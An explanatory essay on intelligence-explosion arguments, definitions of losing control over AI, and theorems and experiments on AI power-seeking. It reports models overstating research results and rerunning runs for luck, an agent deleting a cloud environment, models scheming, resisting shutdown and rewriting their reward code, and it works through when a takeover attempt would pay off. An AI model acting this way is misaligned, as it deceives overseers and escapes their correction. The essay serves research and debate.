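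Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent an explosion. If thinking can readily replace experiments, an explosion is possible with a fixed stock of chips. If it can't, adding AI researchers soon achieves little, just as adding astronomers does when there is only one telescope. Software progress could then explode only if each advance made the next so much easier that progress would run away even with a constant number of human researchers, and nothing in the history of AI resembles that.

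The available data don't settle which case applies. According to Chan and colleagues, the data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But researchers can already predict some results from much smaller experiments, and AI might improve those predictions. Time is also a constraint because the largest training runs can take three months or more, although developers can keep improving a model after its main training. Tadepalli's simulations leave out the chips needed for training and experiments, which is another reason to treat 49 per cent as generous.

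AI could also design better chips, which Sotala and Yampolskiy listed as one route to a sudden jump. But factories take years to build, so this feedback loop would be much slower than one that ran through software alone.

### What AI contributes to AI research

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. At OpenAI, AI's success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate.

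The results vary widely with the kind of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reported success rates of 79 per cent for monitoring training runs, 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis, 43 per cent for building research infrastructure and 25 per cent for writing the software that serves models to users. By the 1/h formula, agents that are very good at monitoring speed up research only by as much as monitoring used to slow it down.

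OpenAI's researchers already use the copying advantage. By October, each was running the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad...* (2026). In a small internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career human engineer paired with a model from 2024.

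People still come up with most of the ideas. Researchers working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, one of them credited OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with key insights. Another had the main idea unaided but got it to work only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

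In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI could invent a training method by itself. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time to improve on a strong existing method. They compared the results with those of a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, taken from a recent human paper that neither AI had seen. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's gain, but its method made training slower, and correcting for this reduced the figure to 15 per cent. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

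Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were. This matters for h as well as for honesty, because people have to check an unreliable researcher's work. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out later and had probably seen the human paper in training, but they also failed to match it, so the difficulty wasn't only in having the idea.

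Agents did no better on two questions from unpublished AI papers. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reported that agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The original researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. They knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But the agents' logs showed clearer failings, as the agents dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

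AI may still be contributing substantially. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. If people did the other 74 per cent at their old speed, the simple formula would cap the speed-up at about 1.35. Naam reported METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal index of AI capabilities rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. The 1.35 and 1.9 figures are compatible because AI also speeds up work that people still direct. But the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

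Progress could still jump. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki recalled that the company had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when one upgraded model suddenly began to produce major results. He thinks pretraining research could see a similar avalanche as soon as 2027, because the field has often missed simple ideas for years. However, he attributes only a smaller part of the field's acceleration in 2026 to automation. The mathematics results make a sudden jump in ideas believable, but a mathematician or a computer can check a proof without training anything, while researchers would have to test many new training ideas on a limited number of chips.

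## What control is and what losing it would mean

According to premise 4, if machines hold power, humans lose control. Whether that is true depends partly on what people must be able to do to count as in control. Researchers define control so differently that the same event can be a loss of control under one definition but not another.

Here, *loss of control* means that humans can no longer reliably both direct and correct AI systems or their decisions. The definition includes correction because people might still be able to give orders after they can no longer tell when something has gone wrong.

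### Telling a car to stop

In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) distinguished four kinds of control using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Under *explicit* control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under *implicit* control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps the hard shoulder. Under *aligned* control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and stops at the next rest stop. Under *delegated* control, it stops at a gym without waiting for an order, because it predicts that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

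Literal obedience is dangerous because orders leave a lot out. A passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop rarely wants it to stop in front of a lorry. A car with good judgement can work out what the passenger means, but it can also get this wrong. If the passenger had just seen smoke coming from the bonnet, they wouldn't want to go on to the next rest stop. Yampolskiy described humanity as "either protected or respected, but not both", and concluded that people can trade some safety for control, or some control for safety, but can't have all of both.

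He also argued that even explicit control can't be complete. If someone orders an AI to "Disobey!", it violates the order whether it obeys or not. The logic is sound, but a soldier couldn't carry out that order either, and nobody concludes that armies are uncontrollable. (Yampolskiy's larger claim, that people can't fully control advanced AI, has other arguments behind it.)

The four kinds describe how the car responds to one order, but not what happens if the passenger objects. If the car heads for the rest stop and the passenger says "No, pull over now," the car is still under control if it pulls over, even though it used a good deal of judgement on the first order, but not if it drives on because it rates its own plan higher. So a system can interpret orders freely and still accept correction. The trade-off between judgement and control is sharpest in emergencies, when there may be no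 time for a second order.

"Aligned control" is also easy to confuse with alignment in general, so Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) renamed it "intention-based control" in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They argue that a system perfectly aligned with its developers would remain controllable, but that developers with strong enough safeguards might also control a misaligned system, much as a prison controls people who want to leave.

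### Setting goals and achieving them

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as people's ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Getting what you want by luck, as when you win the lottery, doesn't count as control. Neither does wanting something that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise. The paper lists four requirements for control, each of which can fail.

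People must be able to *set goals and reset them*. A deadlocked parliament can't set a goal on the issue that divides it. A traveller who refuses to change route when the road to the airport is closed may lose the holiday. AI can make goals harder to change, for example when an organisation has spent so much on a system built for one purpose that it can't afford to pursue another.

They also need a working *control loop* of sensing, deciding and acting, which they repeat as circumstances change. Sensing failed on Air France Flight 447, when ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors and the crew eventually lost control. In 2018 an Uber test car detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her, but its software failed to classify her as a pedestrian or predict her path. Action can fail even after a good decision, as when a doctor prescribes the right antibiotic but it arrives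 too late. Deciding well also requires a good enough model of what you are trying to control, which is a problem for anyone supervising an AI too complex for them to follow.

The third requirement is enough *capacity to meet disturbances*. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, called this the law of requisite variety. A controller's range of responses must match the range of things that can go wrong. If 1,000 kinds of disturbance each need their own response, a controller with 100 responses can't deal with most of them. Timing matters too, because a thermostat that checks the temperature once a year won't keep a room comfortable, however powerful the heating. The capacity must also be available when it is needed. In 2014 the Swiss air force operated only during business hours, so Switzerland had to call on the French and the Italians when an incident happened outside those hours.

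People could overwhelm courts with evidence faked by AI, even if the courts could deal with any one forgery. In that case humans would lose control without any AI gaining it.

Supervising AI raises the same problem. Imagine that a firm's AI systems make 5 million decisions a day and its staff can check 5,000 of them at random. If one decision in 1,000 is wrong, and staff recognise every error they see, they have more than a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one that day. If one in a million is wrong, the systems make about five errors a day and the staff have about a 0.5 per cent chance of catching any. Spot checks can therefore keep common errors under control, but they are likely to miss a rare one that could do more damage than all the common errors together.

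Finally, a system's parts need *goals aligned with those of the whole*. If a driver steals a delivery company's lorry, the company has lost control of its parcels, although the driver fully controls the lorry. Parts can also work against each other. Two booksellers' automatic pricing systems on Amazon reacted to each other until the price of one book passed $23 million.

Giving the parts of a system more freedom usually increases capacity and reduces alignment. A driver with discretion can find a way round a closed road, but can also ignore the company's wishes in more ways. Businesses manage this trade-off, which Yampolskiy describes, by setting limits, offering incentives and checking results, without deciding how the driver takes each corner. That is some reason to think people could control AI systems without directing every step, though an employer also relies on police and courts that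 are stronger than the driver.

The four requirements overlap, so it's often unclear which has failed. In December 2025 an AI agent called Kiro deleted and rewrote a software environment at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. Chin and colleagues present this mainly as a failure of goal-setting, because such outages can stop organisations from meeting and making decisions. It seems more natural to call it a misaligned subsystem with too much access, which also makes the remedy clearer.

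### Whose control, and over what?

On this account, control always belongs to someone and applies at some level. The iceberg opened five of the *Titanic*'s compartments, but the ship could have stayed afloat with four flooded. Its crew could therefore have lost control of four compartments and still brought the passengers to New York. In the same way, a company can lose control of one AI system without losing control of its business.

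The question of who has control matters more for premise 4. If a dictator had complete command of obedient AI systems that ran a country, the premise would be false because a human would be in control, but almost everyone else would have lost control. Uuk and colleagues define loss of control from the developer's point of view, which is sensible for testing AI models but wouldn't reveal this problem.

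Chin and colleagues' definition is too broad to use in premise 4 because it counts many ordinary failures as losses of control, including ones that involve no AI. They infer that systems far below superintelligence can already cause people to lose control. This is true in their sense of the term, but it doesn't show that machines are taking over in the way Turing expected. Their approach does reveal a gap in the premise, since people might keep control of what they care about, such as food, health and political choices, without directly controlling every powerful AI system.

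### How severe and how lasting

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sort events by severity (how many people are affected and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop). A *deviation* does limited harm and is easy to stop, so they don't count it as loss of control. For example, OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase after its user had told it only to find the cheapest option. *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult, perhaps very expensive, but still possible to contain. *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, as human extinction would be.

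They put the upper limit for a deviation at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, which is the US government's 2011 threshold for a national-level cyberattack on data, adjusted for inflation. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. Eight of the 12 were bounded and four were strict. The least damaging came to $30 billion, more than 20 times the threshold, so the scenarios are consistent with this threshold but would be equally consistent with many others.

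A more serious problem is that Stix and colleagues use the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so no scenario on their two-axis graph can be severe but brief, or mild but permanent. They also count only harmful outcomes and leave out human disempowerment as too uncertain. Their graph is a useful scale of the damage that loss of control might do, but it doesn't measure how much control people have lost.

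Official definitions differ mainly on whether the loss of control has to last. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by Stix and colleagues, refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, requires that systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The EU wording, read literally, could cover Operator's unwanted purchase. Stix and colleagues doubt that its drafters meant this, because the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, one that significantly affects the EU market. The 2026 edition of the Safety Report links loss of control to systems that can evade oversight and carry out long-term plans, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities,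 Risks, and Safeguards*.

The Safety Report also distinguishes two ways of losing control, which Uuk and colleagues summarise. In *active loss of control*, AI systems get around human oversight or oppose it, either because someone designed them to or because the behaviour developed unintentionally. In *passive loss of control*, people hand over important decisions to AI systems because they trust them or fear falling behind competitors, and the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. A slow, society-wide version of this is called gradual disempowerment. The EU wording suits active loss better, because people who have lost control passively may still have an off switch but be unable to use it without doing themselves too much harm.

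### Three test cases

The table applies the definitions to an obedient AI running a firm that nobody understands, a benevolent AI that ignores orders, and a brief outage of an automated power grid. The last column uses the definition based on setting and correcting direction.

| Definition | EU Code | Safety Report (2025) | Chin and colleagues | Stix and colleagues | Direction and correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
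| Obedient AI, obscure firm | No loss, unless shutdown is unaffordable | Passive loss, if oversight is no longer practical | Depends on whether the owners can check results | No loss without harm | Loss, if the owners can't spot mistakes |
| Benevolent AI that ignores orders | Loss | Loss, if there is no clear way back | Loss over whatever the AI won't allow | No loss without harm | Loss |
| Brief grid outage | Arguably a brief loss | No loss | Temporary loss at a low level | Deviation, if damage is below $1.4 billion | No loss, if engineers can dependably take over |

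The firm is the hardest case. Suppose it sells insurance, and its AI carries out every order from the owners although nobody understands how it sets prices. Lack of understanding isn't enough for loss of control, because airline passengers don't understand jet engines and still reach their destinations. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, separates five aspects of control: whether a thing follows one's wishes, how well one understands it, and whether one can monitor it, intervene in it, and change or stop it. The owners could do without much understanding if they had independent auditors and could see that the firm was paying its claims. But if all their figures came from the AI and only the AI could interpret them, they would have lost control even though the AI obeyed every order, because they would have no good basis for choosing which orders to give.

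The benevolent AI might run a country's hospitals and food supply very well while ignoring any order it considered harmful. Chin and colleagues' point about the sunrise applies here. If people would be fed whatever they did or wanted, being fed wouldn't show that they controlled the food supply. They might still control their own careers and friendships. But if the AI made a mistake, or if people's values changed over fifty years, nobody could make it change course. This is loss of control even if everyone is better off, so calling it bad requires a further argument. However, an AI that refuses some orders, such as a user's request for help building a weapon, is still under control if its developers or a government can change the rule behind the refusal.

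The grid case shows why cost is a poor measure of control. If an outage affects 10 million people and costs $10 per person per hour, two hours without power cost $200 million, well within the range for a deviation. Three days cost $7.2 billion, which is above the threshold, though the original fault may be the same and only the repair slower. An AI that locked engineers out for ten minutes would do less damage but be a more worrying sign. In one scenario that Stix and colleagues class as bounded, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems. People take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.

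### Is control over AI always good?

Most of these papers treat control over AI as a means to safety. Nyholm points out that the value of control depends on who controls whom. Control over a tool is useful, and many philosophers think self-control is good in itself, but controlling another adult, with slavery as the extreme case, is wrong in itself.

Control over AI could resemble any of these. When a hospital uses an AI system to pursue its own aims, it arguably acts through the system, so controlling the system is a form of self-control. Losing control of it would be a little like getting drunk and then losing control of a car. Nyholm doubts that robots will become persons, but he thinks complete control over a robot that looks and behaves like a human would still symbolise control over a person. Yet giving up control might be unsafe. To avoid this dilemma, he would prefer that people not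 build humanlike robots without a very strong reason. If people do build them, they could control them in a way that acknowledges that controlling real people is wrong.

Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Vacek's reply that the desirable control over AI is considerable but limited. Complete control would defeat the purpose of a machine that can act by itself. Considerable control over other people isn't always wrong. An employer can insist that employees do their work properly, but can't choose their religion. A teacher can stop pupils from cheating, but can't choose their friends. Control over a humanlike robot could have similar limits, based on the job it does.

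This answers Nyholm's worry about symbolism well, but the answer would be weaker if an AI really were a person. Employees can resign, and parents are supposed to use their authority for the child's benefit and give it up as the child matures. A machine built to serve its owners indefinitely would have neither protection. If such a machine were a person, humans might have a moral reason to give up some control over it, even if keeping control were perfectly safe.

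## Whether better problem-solving would cost humans control

Premise 3 is that superior problem-solving brings power, and premise 4 is that humans lose control when machines hold power. The best-known defence of both concerns active loss of control, in which AI systems work against the people who oversee them. It has four steps:

1. Skill at solving problems helps an agent gain influence.
2. An agent's intelligence doesn't determine its goals.
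3. Influence is useful for almost any goal.
4. A capable AI system whose goals are even slightly wrong therefore has a reason to gain influence and to stop people from correcting it.

An *agent* here is a system that acts on its beliefs about the world to achieve its goals. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that a language model isn't much of an agent by itself. But developers can turn it into one by adding software that carries out its plans and feeds the results back to the model.

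The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that intelligence, meaning skill at finding means to an end, doesn't determine goals. For example, a chess program trained to lose would need much the same skill as one trained to win, especially against an opponent who was also trying to lose. If the thesis is true, no level of intelligence guarantees that a machine will work out what is good and pursue it, though its goals needn't be random or bad.

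*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have the same reasons to gain resources and avoid being stopped. The AI researcher Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Even this robot has a reason to survive, because, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) quotes him, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". An agent also has a reason to protect its goals, which matters especially for control because correcting an AI often means changing its goals. For example, a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible has a reason to resist being retrained to want as few as possible, since the retraining would lead to fewer paperclips.

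Sotala and Yampolskiy stress that a powerful AI could be dangerous without malice, merely by being indifferent to human survival. Similarly, a company that drains a marsh to build houses can kill the frogs there without wanting to harm them.

Giving an AI safety rules may not help as much as expected. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, imagines developers who set an AI a goal and tell it in ordinary language what it must not do. If the goal is easy to reach within the rules, there is no problem. If it is hard, the AI has to search for a way to satisfy both, and it will tend to find loopholes, much as a company's lawyers look for ways to raise profits within the letter of the law. A more capable AI would find more loopholes.

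### What gorillas show

Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the prospect of sharing the world with machines more capable than humans. Gorillas are far stronger than people, but their survival now depends mainly on what people do. Hardly anyone wishes them harm, yet people cleared forests for farms and mines, and gorillas had no way to stop them.

The comparison is good evidence for premise 3. Gorillas lost control of their future to humans, who were better at solving problems, even though humans were physically weaker and mostly didn't intend the result. Gorillas can't regain that control because they don't understand the decisions that affect them most, such as where a government allows logging.

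But intelligence alone didn't give humans this advantage. An unarmed person in a forest is no match for a gorilla. Humans became powerful by working in large groups and passing on what they learned. For most of the 300,000 years or so that *Homo sapiens* has existed, they were probably only a minor threat to gorillas. To separate the two factors, Bengio points to the European invasions of the Americas. The invaders weren't more intelligent than the people they conquered, but they had much better weapons and ships. So a group can lose control to another that is no more intelligent but has accumulated more technology.

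Neither comparison gives much support to premise 4. Developers design AI systems, train them and test them before release, but gorillas had no such influence over humans. Humans also wanted land and food from the start, which put them in conflict with gorillas, and the Europeans came for land and gold. The argument has to show that AI systems will have goals that conflict with human interests.

### Clever people don't usually rule

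The philosopher Blay Whitby and his co-author Kane Oliver were early critics of the idea that intelligence leads to power. Whitby and Oliver (2000) responded to de Garis and the engineer Kevin Warwick, who had predicted that machines would dominate humanity. They concluded that this was possible but neither inevitable nor probable. In the part of the paper titled *The supposed inevitability of robot domination*, they observed that the most intelligent or knowledgeable people have never ruled human societies. They thought it understandable that academics would mistakenly expect intelligence to bring power.

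Patel (2026) similarly argues, in *the mistake of conflating intelligence*, that power comes mainly from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to cooperate. Powerful people plainly don't have the most skill with abstract concepts, and if intelligence instead means the ability to achieve one's goals, then Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin must be the most intelligent people in the world. An American president has power because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate, and training an AI to write better code does little to give it that kind of legitimacy.

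These observations compare people with other people, though, and people differ fairly little. A boxer's weight hardly predicts who will win within a weight class, only because the class excludes anyone much heavier. One of Patel's readers asked whether somebody with an IQ of 70 could become president. If machines were as far beyond people as a typical presidential candidate is beyond that person, the history of human politics would be a poor guide.

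Another reply, suggested by Patel's own example, does not assume that machines are cleverer than people. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but Britain had many people like him, and they helped it build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary capitalist means. A second reader objected that this is hardly reassuring, because an AI model that can copy itself and share what it learns is already a collective. Hundreds of thousands of copies, each no better than a competent professional, would have much of what made humans powerful if they could coordinate.

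The social scientist Perri 6 doubted that machines could take control from humans. According to Whitby and Oliver's *The possibility of robot domination*, he argued that purely rational agents find it harder to cooperate than agents who share a culture. He thought machines would also need good judgement and a vast, expensive stock of knowledge about the world. To acquire these, they would have to become full members of human society, and their rise would then look like the ordinary, legitimate acquisition of power. Whitby and Oliver weren't convinced that rational machines would be so bad at cooperating. Perri 6's argument seems especially weak for copies of one model, since they share habits and assumptions from the same training. They might still compete if their users gave them conflicting tasks.

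The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question the link between capability and power for a different reason. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without anyone needing to treat them as a separate species. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on the essay, the central disagreement is about whether more capable models will be more powerful. People who worry about superintelligence assume they will be, and ask how to keep control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor don't accept that assumption, and look for safety in institutions, incentives and regulation. A bank's AI that can recommend loans but can't approve them has little power, however good its recommendations are, and the bank decides whether to let it approve loans.

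This view is right about most present uses of AI, and it gives people something to work on besides the machines' goals. However, institutions may not keep access narrow. A bank whose rivals let AI approve loans in seconds will be tempted to do the same. A system that is good enough at breaking into computers or persuading people may also gain access that nobody meant to give it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that AI's effects could be gradual at first but not stay gradual.

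Premise 3 therefore looks stronger for many coordinated copies with wide access than for one brilliant machine, though it concerns only what such systems could do.

### Would a machine want to dominate?

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun think people worry about takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, their 2019 article in Scientific American, traces this confusion to human evolution. Our ancestors were often violent primates who used intelligence to win status, so intelligence and dominance seem to belong together. AI systems didn't go through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while male elephants fight for dominance. From this, Zador and LeCun infer that seeking dominance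 has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Whitby and Oliver likewise suspected people of projecting their own motives onto machines.

Much of this agrees with the argument it is meant to refute. The orthogonality thesis also implies that intelligence doesn't supply a desire to rule. Instrumental convergence is supposed to explain how an agent could seek power without that desire, and the elephants illustrate it rather well. Males fight because only the strongest get to mate, so dominance is a means to mating. Similarly, a machine with no survival instinct could resist being switched off because its task was unfinished.

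Zador and LeCun make a better argument when they claim that intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it. If developers could set an AI's goals exactly, they could leave out anything that would lead to conflict, but they don't write a model's goals into it. As Bengio points out, engineers design how the system learns, and what it learns is complex and hard to inspect. Language models also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about people who want to survive and get their way. The models might pick up something like these motives without having evolved.

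### What the theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most agents will seek power. The best-known result is by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains this result and argues that it proves much less than people have thought.

Turner's agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a fixed reward. A reward one step later counts for only a fraction γ as much. The power of a state s is

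Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

where V\*(s) is the total discounted reward the agent can get from s by acting as well as possible, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which Turner and colleagues subtract because power concerns the future. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever and receives an average reward of 0.5 per step. A running agent that can move to any of nine states and stay there will choose the best one, which gives an average of 0.9 per step. By this definition, the running agent has power of 0.9 and the shut-down agent has 0.5.

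Turner and colleagues proved that having more options tends to mean having more power, and that agents therefore tend to keep their options open. Here "tends" means that the result holds for at least half of the ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, leaving ties aside. If we shuffle ten different rewards among the same nine states plus shutdown in every possible way, shutdown gets the highest reward in only a tenth of the cases. A patient agent, one with γ close to 1, would avoid shutdown in the other nine-tenths.

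One of Thorstad's objections uses a thought experiment he calls Dreamland. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave, and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has 90 states and there are nine outside, the best reward falls inside Dreamland in 90 of every 99 cases, or about 91 per cent, so most agents would go there. If that prediction is sound, engineers have an easy way to make AI safe. If it fails because a sensible agent would see that all these states are much the same, then counting states is also a poor way to predict whether an agent would avoid shutdown.

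Shuffling rewards is also an odd way to learn about a particular agent. An agent rewarded most for shutting down will shut down, whatever it would have done with its rewards rearranged. The shuffled versions matter only if training could easily have produced one of them instead, and the theorem doesn't cover training.

Even if agents avoid shutdown, it doesn't follow that they will try to disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues' claim that agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others is a conjecture. They use "power" to mean only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those are. Thorstad observes that an agent that wants to save the whales will try to put itself in a better position to do so. He also reports that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow agrees that superintelligent agents may favour keeping their options open, but denies that this would lead them to disempower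 people. Gallow argues that disempowering people could close off options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

Tarsney shows that part of the claim still holds in a more general setting, without Turner's assumptions about rewards over time. In this setting, an agent chooses between positions, each letting it bring about certain outcomes with certain probabilities. If one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is at least as likely to prefer it as the other. But many positions can't be ranked this way.

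Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes. In one position, it can rule out any one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25 per cent and leave the others at about 8 per cent each. If the agent wants only to avoid one outcome, it should take the first position, which guarantees success, while the second gives it about a 92 per cent chance. If it wants only one outcome, it should take the second, which gives it a 25 per cent chance instead of 11 per cent. Nobody can say which position is more powerful without knowing something about the agent's goals.

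This difficulty disappears when absolute power is available, since no position is better for an agent than being able to bring about any outcome it likes. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of getting such power than about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from having it and pursuing power is risky.

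One agent's power needn't reduce anyone else's, either. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings, so each has complete power over the pizza. Conflict starts when they want different toppings and won't defer.

### How wrong would the goals have to be?

A system with slightly wrong goals has a reason to resist correction, but it may have stronger reasons not to. Thorstad notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He separates three claims that people often conflate: that power is useful to most agents, that most agents will pursue some power, and that most agents will pursue so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity. Takeover requires the third claim, but the usual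 arguments support only the first two.

Suppose an AI system would achieve 30 per cent of its goals by cooperating with people, all of them by taking over, and none by trying to take over and failing. If it aims only for the best average result, it should try to take over whenever its chance of success is above 30 per cent. A system whose goals are only slightly wrong would presumably achieve much more by cooperating. If it could achieve 95 per cent of its goals that way, it would need a chance of success above 95 per cent.

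So small errors in an AI's goals are fairly safe while people can still resist. They become dangerous if the system grows so capable that it would almost certainly succeed in seizing power, because then even a small gain makes the attempt worthwhile. An aversion to harming people or seizing power would change the calculation, as Thorstad's scruples do in the bank example. Tarsney replies that someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it. But developers aren't in that position, since they try hard to train AI systems to have this aversion.

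Could training go wrong badly enough to produce an agent with no such scruples? Training has produced the wrong behaviour in many small cases. Researchers rewarded one simulated agent for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes, and it put a bucket over its head so that it could see none. Another agent, trained in a game where keys opened chests, learned to collect keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. In Russell's much worse imaginary example, a superintelligent machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everybody tumours so that it can run more trials.

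Thorstad thinks modern systems understand too much to make mistakes like these. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that a badly worded instruction won't by itself produce Russell's disaster.

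What a model says about hypothetical cases is much weaker evidence about its goals. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system could understand human morality perfectly and not be moved by it. Thorstad himself remarks that a system intent on disempowering humanity wouldn't help itself by saying so. Training against bad behaviour could also lead a system to hide its goals. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann warn that punishing an AI whenever people catch it seeking power could teach it to do so discreetly, or where nobody is looking. What systems do when they think they have something to gain is therefore better evidence than what they say.

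### What experiments had found by mid-2025

Uuk and colleagues published the most systematic review of such evidence in October 2026. They assessed 19 studies of eight properties that the literature describes as important for active loss of control. Some studies covered more than one property, so the review contains 25 assessments.

Three authors separately rated each one for three kinds of validity. *Construct validity* is whether the test measures the property at all, for example whether a model that deceives is pursuing a goal or just following a suggestive prompt. *Content validity* is whether the test covers the whole property. *External validity* is whether the results would carry over to real use. They rated each kind "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and settled disagreements by majority vote.

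Uuk and colleagues classed a study's evidence as "speculative" if it had any "insufficient" rating. Otherwise, they classed the property as "highly plausible" or "highly implausible", depending on what the study found, if the evidence had at least two "reasonable" ratings, and as "weakly" plausible or implausible if it had fewer. They then combined the studies of each property. The last column below gives the results they would have reached with stricter or more generous ratings.

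| Property | Meaning | For / against | Verdict | Strict to generous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agency | Planning and acting without supervision | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing a wrong goal that worked in training | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
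| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in the reward | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
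| Strategic deception | Misleading people to get a result | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

The overall verdict on loss of control was "weakly plausible". This label describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the risk. A risk could be very likely and still get this label if nobody had tested it well.

The evidence for strategic deception is the broadest. In several studies, models pretended to share their developers' aims or schemed against instructions. In most of these studies, however, the researchers had told or strongly nudged the model to pursue a conflicting goal, and one study found that leading models mostly failed at stealth.

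The evidence for self-preservation has a similar weakness. One team put 16 models into fictional crises, and the models acted to avoid shutdown. But the scenario left them no way to protect their goals except harmful action, so they may simply have been solving the problem they were given. In another study, a model acted to keep its preferences from being changed, but did so much less often once the researchers removed the explicit information about that threat.

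The most surprising result came from a study of reward hacking, in which researchers trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. In under 1 per cent of attempts, the models then rewrote the code that calculated their own reward, which nobody had trained them to do. Further training against cheating didn't eliminate this behaviour. It is unclear how often it would arise without such an artificial series of tasks.

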